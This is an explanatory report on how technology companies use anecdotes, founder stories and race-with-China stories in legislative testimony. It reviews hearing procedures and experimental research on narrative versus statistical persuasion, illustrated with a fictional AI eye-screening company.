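# How Technology Companies Use Stories to Persuade Legislators

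## What counts as a story in legislative testimony?

A story in legislative testimony is an account of people and events that a witness gives a committee, in writing or in person, to argue for or against a law. It can replace data or accompany it. Technology executives tell committees how they started out, whom their products helped and what their country stands to lose to a rival. Critics of their companies tell stories too. Political scientists and researchers in communication and public health have studied how such accounts affect lawmakers, but most of their experiments on legislators concern health and social policy, so applying the results to technology requires inference.

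### One claim, three tellings

Suppose a company sells an AI program that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. A Senate committee is considering a bill that would require a federal licence before clinics may use such programs, and the company's chief executive wants the senators to drop it. She claims that the program saves people's sight. (The company, the patient and the figures are fictional.) She could make the claim with a rate:

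> In a trial at 40 clinics, the program found 91 of every 100 cases of eye damage. The clinics' own doctors found 78.

She could describe one user:

> Rosa drives a school bus in a county with no eye doctor. At a routine visit, a nurse photographed her eyes, the program flagged a leaking blood vessel, and a specialist treated it in time for her to keep driving.

Or she could make the program a chapter in the nation's rise:

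> Americans crossed a continent by rail and walked on the moon. Now American engineers are saving people's sight with a computer. China wants the world's clinics to run on its software, and this licence would give it the lead.

The trial result is statistical evidence, meaning figures that summarise many cases, such as a rate, an average or a measured effect. In *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support*, Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) point out that such figures can show how common a problem is, how two things vary together, or what causes what. The figure of 91 in 100 is a rate. The gap between 91 and 78 is closer to a measured effect, if the doctors and the program examined the same patients.

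Technical evidence includes statistical evidence, but also test results, engineering facts and expert analysis of how a system behaves. For the eye program, it would include the number of false alarms in healthy eyes, the loss of accuracy with older cameras, and any changes the engineers have made since the trial. A senator who hears only "91 of every 100" learns none of this. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, the political scientists Ban, Park and You draw a similar line between "analytical" information, which consists of falsifiable statements about the policy under consideration, and anecdotes and personal information. They argue that anecdotes help politicians understand and connect with their constituents, but that the technical work of making policy needs analytical information.

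Rosa's case is an anecdote, a story about one real case offered as evidence for a general claim. (Within the fiction, Rosa is real.) *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence* (Hoeken, 2001) explains what makes each type of evidence strong. A single example supports a claim by analogy, so its strength depends on how closely it resembles the case at issue. A statistic supports a claim by generalisation, so it is stronger when it covers more cases and they represent the rest well. Causal evidence explains why an effect should occur, and it must account for other factors that might interfere.

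These tests raise different doubts about the eye program. Rosa's county may have little in common with a city full of specialists. The 40 clinics may all have owned new cameras. The causal explanation is that a photograph at a routine visit catches damage before the patient notices it, but this helps only patients who can then get to a specialist.

### The parts of a policy story

A story is an account with a setting, characters, a plot that links cause to effect, and a point. Much of the research uses "narrative" to mean the same thing. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) use the two words interchangeably in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, but acknowledge that some scholars keep "narrative" for the broad outlook that a society shares.

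This report identifies the parts of a story using the Narrative Policy Framework, a research programme that studies policy debates as contests between stories with heroes, villains and victims. *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework* (Jones, McBeth and Shanahan, 2022) describes the most common elements of these stories. The setting is the context of the action, including geography, legal rules and any evidence the narrator thinks relevant. The characters include victims, who suffer harm or may suffer it, villains, who cause it, and heroes, who offer hope of ending it. The plot connects the characters to one another and to the setting. The moral is usually a policy solution or a call to action.

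A story can include a statistic, since evidence can be part of the setting. The executive could put her trial result inside Rosa's story. She would still be choosing what to tell the senators and what to leave out, and the nine patients in every hundred whose damage the program missed would be awkward to include.

Three kinds of story matter most for technology testimony. The first is the personal anecdote, such as Rosa's. The second is the founder story, which credits a company's origin to the character, struggle and daring of the person who started it. The executive might say that her father went blind because nobody checked his eyes, and that she wrote the first version of the program in a rented garage after eleven investors turned her down. The third is the race story, in which one's country must beat a rival, usually China, to a technology or lose its security and values. It gives a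 plot to national exceptionalism, the belief that one's nation is unlike others in its virtue or mission and ought to lead.

The fictional testimony breaks down as follows.

| Part | Rosa's case | Founder story | Race story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | A county with no eye doctor | A rented garage and a family illness | A world market that two powers want to lead |
| Victim | Rosa | The founder's father | Americans, if their country falls behind |
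| Villain | The disease, and then the licence | The investors who refused her | China, with the licence as its helper |
| Hero | The program and its makers | The founder | American engineers |
| Plot | Photograph, warning, treatment, sight saved | Loss, refusal, persistence, success | Old triumphs, a rival's advance, a lead at risk |
| Solution | Drop the licence | Trust the founder and drop the licence | Drop the licence and win |

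Only the executive's last line connects Rosa's story to licences. The plot supports the claim that the program helped Rosa, but it gives no reason to think that a licensed program would have failed her, which the solution assumes. The founder story is even less relevant to the bill, because a founder's persistence is not evidence that her software is accurate.

A character in a story can be a nation as well as a bus driver. Niederdeppe and colleagues note that researchers in communication and psychology have mostly studied stories about individuals, whereas recent work in policy studies gives more attention to groups, organisations and communities as heroes, villains and victims. Researchers also differ on how much a text must contain to count as a story. Jones and colleagues report that, by the usual convention in the Narrative Policy Framework, a policy narrative needs only one character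 and some reference to a policy. "Patients need this program, so reject the licence" would qualify. To distinguish that sentence from Rosa's case, researchers often add up the narrative elements in a text and call the total its "narrativity". Two studies of "narrative" may therefore have tested very different things.

### How a hearing works

People can testify before a US Senate committee only if invited. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, committee staff find and often interview possible witnesses, and the chair usually sends the formal invitation. Committees generally try to include a range of views, but they may invite only people who hold a particular one. They can subpoena anyone who declines, but most people accept gladly because a hearing lets them publicise their views.

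In either chamber, a majority of a committee's minority-party members can insist on at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose, though the Senate rule exempts the Appropriations Committee. They rarely do so formally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), the House rule has served largely as a "backstop", and in most hearings the majority invites the minority's witnesses after negotiation.

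Committee chairs still control who testifies, according to Ban and colleagues, and their choice of witnesses affects how much analysis a committee hears. The researchers' data cover 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Of the witnesses they could classify, federal officials made up about 25 per cent, corporations 8.85 per cent, trade associations 6.48 per cent, and citizens 2.77 per cent. Committees hear from companies more than three times as often as from citizens such as Rosa, and if her story reaches the senators, the company may well be the one telling it. In House transcripts, where witnesses averaged about 1,900 words each, officials used about 32 more analytical keywords per hearing than citizens did. Counting keywords is a rough way to measure analysis, but the ranking of witnesses is plausible.

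Who is invited to testify also depends on the purpose of the hearing. Committees invited researchers and officials at higher rates when they had no particular bill before them, and turned more to trade associations, unions and membership groups when they did. In *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025), Ban, Park and You suggest that members are freer to look for expert analysis before their committee has a position to defend. The fictional hearing on the licence bill comes at the later stage, when witnesses help to build a case.

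According to a companion Congressional Research Service guide of the same title, Senate witnesses generally submit a written statement at least one day before the hearing, and individual committees often set a deadline of 24 to 72 hours. Committees seldom limit the statement's length, but witnesses usually give only a shortened version in the room. House rules similarly tell committees to require written statements in advance, as far as practicable, and to hold witnesses to "brief summaries" when they speak. A witness with a few minutes on a live broadcast has good reason to use them to talk about Rosa and leave the false-alarm rate in the written statement.

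House witnesses from outside government must also attach a disclosure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), it includes a curriculum vitae, related federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months, related payments from foreign governments, and any post as director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The disclosure would have to include the executive's position, but not the data behind her claims.

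After witnesses testify, legislators question them. Each House member has five minutes per witness, although a committee can vote to allow longer questioning. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but several of its committees set their own, some of them also at five minutes. The parties commonly take turns, and staff often draft the questions. Five minutes is little time to establish how a company ran a trial. Senators can send written questions afterwards, and a committee may print the answers in the hearing record along with charts and research. Witnesses rarely testify under oath at legislative hearings, though sworn testimony is more common in investigations and confirmations.

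British select committees, which examine the work of government departments, gather evidence differently. According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), an inquiry starts with a public call for written evidence, to which anyone may reply. The committee often picks its witnesses from the people who reply. Members prefer to begin with questions, so witnesses rarely make opening statements, and they may not show slides. The committee then usually publishes a report. The government should respond within two months, but the committee cannot compel anyone to act on the report.

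An executive in London would therefore have less chance to deliver a prepared story, but she could still tell one in answer to a question. In training slides for researchers, UK Parliament (2021) advised witnesses to refer to a real person, without naming them, rather than to a vague problem.

### What a study can measure

A story can affect a legislator in several ways, which researchers measure separately. The mildest effect is attention, as when senators ask about Rosa or reporters write about her. Belief is what the legislator thinks is true, for instance that the program detects damage better than doctors do. Stated support is the position a legislator gives when asked, perhaps in an anonymous survey. Intention to act is a plan to do something, such as speak against the licence. A vote is a public act. The furthest effect is on the text of the law, which might gain a clause that exempts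 eye programs.

Most experiments don't measure votes. Winett and colleagues asked state legislators about their support for childcare policies, their beliefs about the pros and cons, and their intention to advocate for them. Niederdeppe and colleagues gave 496 state legislators messages about neighbourhoods without supermarkets, then recorded the thoughts that came to mind and their support for three policies. One legislator responded, "I doubt the location of a supermarket is going to fix Jason's problem." This is counterarguing, or thinking of objections to a message while taking it in. Psychologists suspect that being absorbed in a story suppresses it.

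People can judge an argument to be good without believing its conclusion. Hoeken had 324 Dutch participants read a fictional news report in which a mayor claimed that a new cultural centre would make a profit. Readers rated a causal explanation as a stronger argument than the example of one successful centre elsewhere, but they were no more inclined to accept the mayor's claim after reading the explanation than after reading the example. Legislators may likewise call testimony compelling without changing their minds, or be slightly persuaded by an anecdote they dismiss.

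Some studies do observe legislators' conduct. The political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed state legislators on pending bills and found that they cosponsored those bills, or publicly signed on as backers, more often, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Cosponsoring is a bigger commitment than answering a survey, but it is not a vote, and Zelizer tested informative briefings, not stories. Votes and statutes are harder to trace to any one message because party, constituents and other lobbyists also influence them. A senator may remember Rosa's story and believe what it says about the program, but still vote for the licence because she wants future programs checked.

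## Why might a story persuade better than a statistic?

A senator can learn more about the eye program from a trial at 40 clinics than from Rosa's story. Advocates still tell stories like hers, and psychologists, communication researchers and economists have proposed several reasons they might work. Researchers tested most of these ideas on ordinary adults who read short messages, so applying the results to legislators is an inference.

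### Absorption and ease

A listener can become so absorbed in a story that she stops noticing the room. Researchers call this transportation, an idea that the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave its standard form in 2000. *There's More to the Story* (Skurka, Niederdeppe and Winett, 2020) explains that absorption should distance a listener from her own beliefs and make her less inclined to counterargue, so she drifts towards beliefs that fit the plot. For example, a senator picturing the nurse's photograph may not think about false alarms.

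Much of the evidence that transportation, or absorption in a story, persuades people is correlational. People who report more transportation also tend to hold more of the story's beliefs afterwards, but they may be more easily absorbed by stories they already agree with.

Stories may also be easier to follow than statistics. *Touching Tales for Touchy Topics?* (Brooks, 2023) cites Bullock and colleagues (2021) for the view that narrative helps people process the information it contains. Other psychologists have found that people mistake ease of understanding for truth. If stories persuade better only because they are easier to understand, a plainly worded statistic such as "91 of every 100" should remove most of their advantage.

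A story can influence even a listener who knows it is irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) had 1,500 people estimate how favourably analysts rated hypothetical companies. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad, for each company, and for half the companies it came with a matching short story. They then learned whether the verdict concerned that company or an unrelated one. A rational participant would discard an unrelated verdict and return to her starting estimate. Unrelated verdicts still shifted estimates by about 1 percentage point when shown alone and by 4.2 points when shown with a story.

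The gap of about three points is small, but it remained after an explicit correction. It disappeared when the researchers used neutral stories, so the effect seems to depend on the story's slant. Musolff and colleagues think that vivid detail changes a person's starting point by bringing similar companies to mind. After the correction, she can take back what she concluded from the verdict, but not the change in her starting point. About a third of the effect came from people who denied that the story had influenced them.

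### Memory

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, asked participants to guess whether a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product was positive. Each participant saw a statistic about one product, for example that 4 of 13 sampled reviews were positive. They read about a single review of another, such as Justin's account of stale sushi and a rude waiter, and got no extra information about a third. Participants guessed immediately and again a day later, and more accurate guesses improved their chance of winning $30.

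Graeber and colleagues (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024) report that statistics moved beliefs more than stories at first. After a day, however, statistics had lost 73 per cent of their effect and stories only 32 per cent. At those rates, if a story first moved beliefs by 50 points and a statistic by 100, the story's effect would be 34 points the next day and the statistic's 27.

The difference came from whether people could recall the information at all. Participants failed to recall what they had seen in 73 per cent of cases for statistics and 39 per cent for stories. Stories had almost no advantage among those who correctly remembered the type of information and whether it was good or bad. Graeber and colleagues explain this by interference, in which similar memories get in each other's way. Fractions are easy to confuse with one another, while a story like Justin's meal is more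 distinctive. The gap between stories and statistics widened as the number of products rose from one to three to six. When the researchers asked people to imagine a typical review to go with a statistic, the statistic's effect lasted longer, although its immediate effect did not change.

In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the researchers add that stories lose their advantage when people hear many similar ones. A senator who hears a dozen figures in a morning may remember only Rosa, but if every witness brings a patient, the senator may have trouble telling Rosa's story from the others.

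The loss may also be steeper for imaginary products than for political issues. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) reports 20 survey experiments on political persuasion through information, in which the effects were positive, small, similar across people, and lasting. People may remember facts about a current political question longer than the rating of a made-up restaurant.

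### One victim, and who gets the blame

People often give more help to one identified person than to a group. In research reviewed by Skurka and colleagues, Kogut and Ritov (2005) found that people felt more distress for a single victim than for several. Later researchers named this pattern "compassion fade". The problem may be large numbers rather than statistics in general. *Study Finds People Are More Politically Engaged by Anecdotes* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2019) reports that the political scientists Adam Levine and Yanna Krupnikov found that sympathetic stories and percentages both engaged people more with health-care costs than raw counts did.

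A story about one person can also lead people to blame that person. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that viewers tended to hold individuals responsible for social problems after watching television news about particular people, and society responsible after watching news about general conditions. Someone who hears about Rosa might wonder why she hadn't had her eyes checked. In two later experiments by Barry and colleagues (2013), people who read about one obese child were less supportive of policies against obesity than people who read a general account, partly because they blamed the child.

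Skurka and colleagues tested whether a story about an individual necessarily has this effect. They randomly assigned 1,975 American adults to read one of several stories or no story. Some read about Cynthia, a Philadelphia mother who struggled to find healthy food for her daughter. Others read a story with the same plot about whole neighbourhoods. Both versions described fast-food outlets, missing grocery stores and advertising, and how local organisations then brought in supermarkets and farmers' markets. Participants then rated six policies from 1 to 7.

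Average support was 4.92 among people who read nothing, 5.13 among those who read the neighbourhood story and 5.22 among those who read Cynthia's. To compare gaps like these across studies, researchers divide them by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread, and call the result Cohen's *d*. The standard deviation here was about 1.3 points, so *d* was 0.16 for the neighbourhood story and 0.23 for Cynthia's. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.23 means that a random reader of Cynthia's story would be more supportive than a random person who read nothing about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the story had no effect. An effect of this size leads few people to change sides, but that may be enough to decide a close vote.

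The difference between the two stories (*d* = 0.07) was small enough that it could be due to chance. Readers felt more warmth and empathy for Cynthia than for the neighbourhoods, and those feelings were associated with higher support. But after the researchers controlled for such reactions, her story did slightly worse than the collective one, and they could not identify why. Transportation and counterarguing explained little, because readers of the two versions hardly differed on either.

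Cynthia's readers listed slightly more thoughts about outside causes than the other readers did, although Iyengar's argument would predict fewer. Skurka and colleagues suspect this is because the story placed her among shops and advertisements she did not control. The risk that readers will blame a character may therefore depend on how much of the setting the narrator includes. The experiment can't show that stories persuade better than statistics, because the comparison group read nothing.

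### A plot that turns a pattern into a cause

A listener may accept the causal links in a plot because the facts around them are true. Suppose that four states have decided whether to require a licence for eye programs:

| State | Dropped the licence | Gained a thriving eye-software firm | Blindness fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

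Blindness fell in one of the two states that kept the licence and in one of the two that dropped it, so the licence made no difference. But a lobbyist could truthfully say that the only state with a thriving firm had dropped the licence, and that blindness fell there. He could then tell a story in which dropping the licence lets firms thrive, and thriving firms save people's sight.

A listener who accepts this chain would reason that a state that drops the licence has a one-in-two chance of a thriving firm. With a firm, blindness seems certain to fall. Without one, it fell in one state out of three. The listener would conclude that blindness has a ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓, or two-in-three, chance of falling if the state drops the licence, and a one-in-three chance if the state keeps it and gets no firm. The story makes dropping the licence seem to double the chance, although the true chance is one in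 two either way.

The states are invented, but Charles and Kendall (2023), in *Causal Narratives*, used datasets with this pattern. They gave the columns neutral labels such as "choice" and "payoff" so that participants would have no prior opinions, and paid participants more for good outcomes. Stories of this kind pushed participants' choices in the predicted direction, though by less than the calculation implies. Recommending the same action without a story worked almost as well, because participants then noticed the misleading pattern themselves. In a second dataset, the recommended action led to the good outcome less often, but the story still drew people towards it.

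The same table supports the opposite story. Among the three states without a thriving firm, blindness fell only where the licence stayed, so a state that can't count on attracting a firm should keep the licence. Charles and Kendall found that a story with this structure also influenced choices when the action had no real effect, but had little influence when the action had one.

Correcting these stories only partly undid their effect. After participants saw a story, the researchers summarized the true relationship for them and recommended the best policy. On average, participants' choices then fell between that policy and the one the story had led them to choose. Other participants, whom the researchers paid to write helpful advice, sometimes invented false causal stories and acted on them. This kind of persuasion can work without a sympathetic character or a narrator who means to deceive.

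### When an anecdote is the rational choice

Each explanation so far involves some lapse by the listener, who forgets the figures or mistakes a pattern for a cause. In *Anecdotes or Statistics?* (2026), the economists Bardhi and Bobkova argue that an advocate may do better with an anecdote even if everyone who hears it reasons perfectly. They presented an earlier version of the model at the American Economic Association's *Economic Theory* (2026) session. The model works like this:

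1. An advocate needs a certain share of citizens to vote for a policy. They are sceptical and need good news to persuade them.
2. The policy will affect each citizen differently, and nobody yet knows how. Its effects on similar people tend to be similar.
3. The advocate commits in advance to reveal either the exact average effect on all citizens or the exact effect on one named citizen.
4. Each citizen updates her expectation for herself by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The average counts for more if she is typical of the population, and the single case counts for more if she resembles the person in it.
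5. The citizens vote.

Bardhi and Bobkova identify two opposing effects. The "umbrella effect" is that everyone responds more strongly to a statistic because it covers the whole population. The "wild-card effect" is that a single case varies more than an average, where highs and lows partly cancel out, so one person's result is more likely to be spectacular.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the forces interact. Suppose that every voter expects the policy to lower her welfare by one point and will vote for it only if she comes to expect no loss. The average effect has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the effect on Rosa has a standard deviation of 2 points. The table compares a bus driver who resembles Rosa with an office worker who doesn't.

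| | Bus driver | Office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Change in expectation per point of good news in the average | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Change in expectation per point of good news about Rosa | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Good news needed in the average | 0.83 points | 1.25 points |
| Good news needed about Rosa | 1.11 points | 5 points |
| Chance that the average is good enough | 20% | 11% |
| Chance that Rosa's result is good enough | 29% | Under 1% |

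Both voters respond more to each point of news in the average than in Rosa's case. Her case is still more likely to win over the bus driver, because one person's result is fairly often 1.11 points above expectations, while an average is less often 0.83 points above. The office worker has so little in common with Rosa that almost nothing about her case would persuade him. An advocate who needs only people like the bus driver should use Rosa's case, and one who also needs people like the office worker should use the average.

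An anecdote generally persuades better than a statistic when a policy needs only a narrow consensus, but worse when it needs a broad one. In the earlier version, Bardhi and Bobkova also found that an advocate who can present only one case should choose the median citizen, and that anecdotes become more attractive as citizens become more alike. As the number of anecdotes grows, their combined effect approaches that of the statistic. If the advocate can choose how many people to average over, the best evidence is a "local statistic" about a group somewhat larger than the coalition she needs. By analogy, a company that needs one wavering senator might do well to cite results from that senator's state.

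In this model, the advocate is rational to use an anecdote because it gives her better odds, and citizens are rational to respond because a similar person's experience is informative. This depends on step 3, where the advocate commits before she knows how the case turned out. A company that searches its records for its happiest patient already knows the outcomes when it chooses. *Persuading with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2021) analyses a sender whose method of choosing is hidden from the listener. Even a small difference between the sender's and listener's preferences can bias the choice considerably, and the listener has to allow for that.

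The supplement to a companion article, *The Power of Anecdotes* (2026), covers a single receiver who approves a policy if she believes that enough cases will succeed, which is closer to a committee's position. Bardhi and Bobkova show that a successful case raises her estimate of the overall result by its rarity multiplied by its reach. Reach measures how closely the case is connected to the others. Rarity is the square root of the odds against success, so it equals 1 for a case with an even chance and 3 for one with a one-in-ten chance. Among cases with the same reach, a less likely success raises her estimate more, but an advocate who commits to an unlikely case in advance will usually have to report a failure. The advocate's best choice is the case most likely to succeed among those whose success would be enough to persuade.

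### How large is the advantage?

Skurka and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Braddock and Dillard (2016), which pooled the results of earlier studies and found that stories change beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour compared with no message or an unrelated one. Most of those studies, however, concerned personal choices such as healthy living, so the finding may not apply to support for a law.

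The results are less consistent when the alternative is a statistic. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers and found that the more persuasive form of evidence depends on emotional engagement. Anecdotes were more persuasive when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the audience was personally affected. Statistics were more persuasive when the stakes felt lower or the issue affected other people. Rosa's case concerns health, which favours the anecdote, but it happened to someone else, which favours the statistic. For a bill on software procurement, these results would favour the statistic.

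*Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, a meta-analysis by Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), found that stories in environmental messages raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act. Video strengthened the effect on perceived risk. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on presentation, and was stronger when the figures were local. These are averages, and a particular story may not persuade better than a good factual report. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,654 people read either a letter from an imagined person or child of the future or a factual climate report. The letters did no better than the report at increasing support for climate policy or donations.

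Results are also mixed on controversial subjects. *The Personal is Political* (2025) found that personal accounts of abortion reached a wider audience and were more persuasive than other appeals. In another study on abortion, Brooks showed 438 people a television storyline and varied how it presented the main character. A negative presentation made attitudes to abortion less favourable, but a positive one had no visible effect.

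British researchers found the same asymmetry with evidence about policies. In three experiments reported in *Negative Anecdotes Reduce Policy Support*, they showed 901 people evidence for or against six measures, including a tax on meat and 20 mph speed limits. Favourable statistics and favourable anecdotes did not significantly raise support, even in combination. This suggests that pairing Rosa's story with the trial data may not help, although Jaramillo, Horne and Goldwater, in *The impact of anecdotal information on medical decision-making*, cite earlier studies in which the pairing beat either alone. Anecdotes against a policy lowered both support for it and belief that it would work, though adding a favourable statistic sometimes softened the effect.

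*How Different Types of Evidence Effect Public Policy Support*, BR-UK's account of one of the experiments, describes a negative anecdote in which household energy quotas would fail because people with high incomes would pay their way out. This is closer to a prediction than to a story about a real case, and it may persuade partly because it appeals to fairness. Many participants raised fairness and personal freedom when explaining their answers, and evidence that a policy works doesn't address either concern.

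If the asymmetry holds for legislators, an executive who opposes a licence might do better to leave out Rosa and describe a clinic that had to switch the program off while it waited for a permit, and a patient whose damage nobody caught.

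## Do stories move legislators in controlled experiments?

Few researchers have tested stories on elected officials, and their results conflict. In one experiment, a story outweighed a statistic that contradicted it. In two others, legislators who read a story supported the policy no more than legislators who read nothing. The researchers assigned messages at random, so the groups should have differed only in what they read. None tested a technology company's story.

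### Getting an official's attention

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the experiment closest to technology testimony. In late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, the researchers and a nonpartisan AI think tank e-mailed about 7,300 US state legislators to invite them to a webinar on AI. Some e-mails told a story, others gave neutral facts with fact sheets, and the control e-mail only described the think tank and linked to its website. The researchers also varied the theme. Some e-mails covered growing competition between the United States and China, and others covered ethical problems, such as the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

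The researchers counted who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, their journal article on the experiment, reports that stories raised engagement by 34 per cent over the control e-mail and expert information raised it by 28 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 offices had responded to the control e-mail (an invented figure), about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Messages about ethics drew as much engagement as messages about economics and competition, regardless of party, so appeals to the race with China do not seem to have been especially effective.

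Schiff and Schiff call the stories "persuasive", but clicks show interest, and the researchers did not measure anyone's views on AI policy. Someone who opened the story about China may have wanted to check it. Staff may also have done the clicking, since the e-mails went to legislative offices. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

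Data can also attract attention without prompting further engagement. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) e-mailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health. Legislators had said in surveys that they wanted local figures and cost estimates, and Republicans had been especially keen. The researchers therefore sent some legislators figures for their own state with estimates of what the problem cost its public services, others only the state figures, and others only national ones.

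For the first e-mail, 22.8 per cent of those offered state figures and costs opened the message, compared with 14.8 per cent of those offered state figures alone and 18.5 per cent of those offered national figures. The increase came from Democrats, not from Republicans, who had expressed the stronger preference for this kind of evidence. Including both state figures and costs did not lead more people to click through to the policy brief or ask to consult the researcher.

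Even the increase in opened e-mails is uncertain. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version so that legislators in the same state would not forward different e-mails to one another. This left 50 units to compare, and legislators in one state may behave alike for reasons unrelated to the message. The differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers used a model that accounted for this.

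### A patient against a percentage

The political scientist Daniel Cruz tested what happens when a story and a statistic conflict. His paper *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites* (2025) reports three experiments with elected officials in Chile. He contacted roughly 2,700 officials, and about 300 took part, most of them local councillors and mayors. In the main experiment, they read about Jorge, a patient at a public hospital, and about the share of the hospital's users who complained. They then rated the hospital from 1 to 10.

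| Jorge's experience | Users who complained | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | About 1% | 4.3 |
| Excellent | About 20% | 6.8 |

Officials rated one hospital 2.5 points higher than the other, even though its complaint rate was twenty times as high. One patient's experience is very weak evidence about a hospital that treats thousands, so a careful reader would have put far more weight on the complaint rate.

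Cruz's experiment shows that the story outweighed the figure, but it can't show that the officials ignored the statistics, as he concludes. The story and the figure both differed between his two groups. The story might have shifted the result by 2.5 points and the figure by nothing, but the story could equally have shifted it by 4 points and the figure by 1.5 points in the opposite direction. To tell which, he would have needed groups in which the story and the figure agreed. Cruz acknowledges that he can't measure the effect of each alone, and explains that he had too few officials for more groups.

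The figure may also have been hard to interpret. Surveys of Chilean municipal health services put dissatisfaction at around 17 per cent, so a complaint rate of 20 per cent is fairly ordinary and 1 per cent is excellent. Officials who did not know this had nothing to compare the rate with, but anyone can tell that a patient who vows never to return was dissatisfied. Senators would have the same difficulty if a witness told them that a program finds "91 of every 100" cases without adding that doctors find 78.

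Cruz then gave the same test to 1,325 members of the Chilean public. They rated the hospital much as the officials had, although officials who read the bad story rated it slightly lower, at 4.3 against the public's 4.8. Officials seemed about as easily swayed by a single case as the public. This supports using research on the public as a rough guide to officials, at least when they are judging something they have no settled view on.

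In his second experiment, officials read either about Juan, who had complained about the tax service, or about the percentage of users who complained. After some unrelated questions, they wrote down what they remembered. Coders who didn't know which text each official had read scored the answers from 0 (nothing relevant) to 2 (specific). The average was 0.79 for the story and 0.59 for the percentage. This matches Graeber and colleagues' finding that stories are easier to recall, though the officials only had to remember the text until later in the same survey.

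The last experiment found no advantage for stories. Officials chose whether they would rather read an article on wildfires or one on drought. Cruz varied which headline focused on a person's experience and which described the general problem. Between 79 and 86 per cent chose drought whichever headline focused on a person, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### One boy and a map

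A sympathetic character can also give a legislator something to argue with. Niederdeppe and colleagues tested this in 2012 with 496 state legislators, 6.8 per cent of those they invited. Some read about Jason, a real boy in Philadelphia who struggled to lose weight in a neighbourhood without good food shops. Others read an almost identical story about the city's children in general. Half the readers of each version also saw a map of US "food deserts", poor areas with no supermarket nearby. A fifth group read nothing.

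The table shows how many objections legislators wrote down and how strongly they supported one of the three policies, grants to help small grocers sell healthy food.

| Message | Objections per legislator | Support for the grants (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Jason's story | 0.46 | 3.10 |
| Jason's story and the map | 0.22 | 3.35 |
| The city's children | 0.19 | 3.61 |
| The city's children and the map | 0.22 | 3.34 |
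| No message | – | 3.24 |

Jason's story on its own drew about twice as many objections as any other version, including the one that added the map. Niederdeppe and colleagues suggest that legislators doubt whether one person is typical, and that the map eased this doubt by showing how common the problem was. Adding the map made no difference to objections when the story was already about a whole community.

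The results for support are much weaker. The effect of the map on support differed between the two stories (*p* = .04), but about half of that difference came from the community story doing worse with the map than without it, which the researchers had not predicted. None of the four messages raised support for any of the policies significantly above that of legislators who read nothing. Legislators who wrote more objections supported the policies less, but the objections need not have caused the opposition, since people who already disliked a policy would find more to object to.

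This suggests that an executive telling Rosa's story should say how many counties have no eye doctor. Senators might then spend less time wondering whether Rosa is unusual, but the experiment gives no reason to expect them to be more willing to drop the licence.

### A childcare story that may have backfired

Winett and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a story wins legislators' support. Between August and November 2019 they invited 7,387 state and territorial legislators to take part, with up to eight reminder e-mails and three rounds of calls. They analysed answers from 623, or about 8 per cent. Each legislator saw one of the following:

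- no message
- a plain argument of about 520 words for public spending on childcare
- a story of about 670 words that made the same argument through Alisha and Jason, a working couple in Denver who could not find affordable care for their two children
- the plain argument and a shorter version of the story

The policies were subsidies for families, incentives for new childcare centres, and money to train staff and pay them a living wage. Legislators rated their support from 1 to 7 and said how likely they were to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask staff for a brief. They also rated statements for and against public spending on childcare.

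The story did worse than both the plain argument and no message on all four measures, although the researchers had expected it to do best. In the table, *p* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the messages made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when *p* is below .05.

| Outcome (1–7 scale) | Story compared with no message | Story compared with plain argument |
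|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies | −0.27 (*p* = .210) | −0.31 (*p* = .174) |
| Intention to act | −0.36 (*p* = .044) | −0.24 (*p* = .205) |
| Agreement with statements in favour | −0.30 (*p* = .063) | −0.37 (*p* = .031) |
| Agreement with statements against | +0.42 (*p* = .022) | +0.49 (*p* = .012) |

Winett and colleagues interpret the fall in intention to act as a backfire, meaning the message moved its audience away from the view it was meant to support. The drop was about 0.23 in Cohen's *d*, the same size as the gain that Cynthia's story produced among the public in Skurka and colleagues' experiment.

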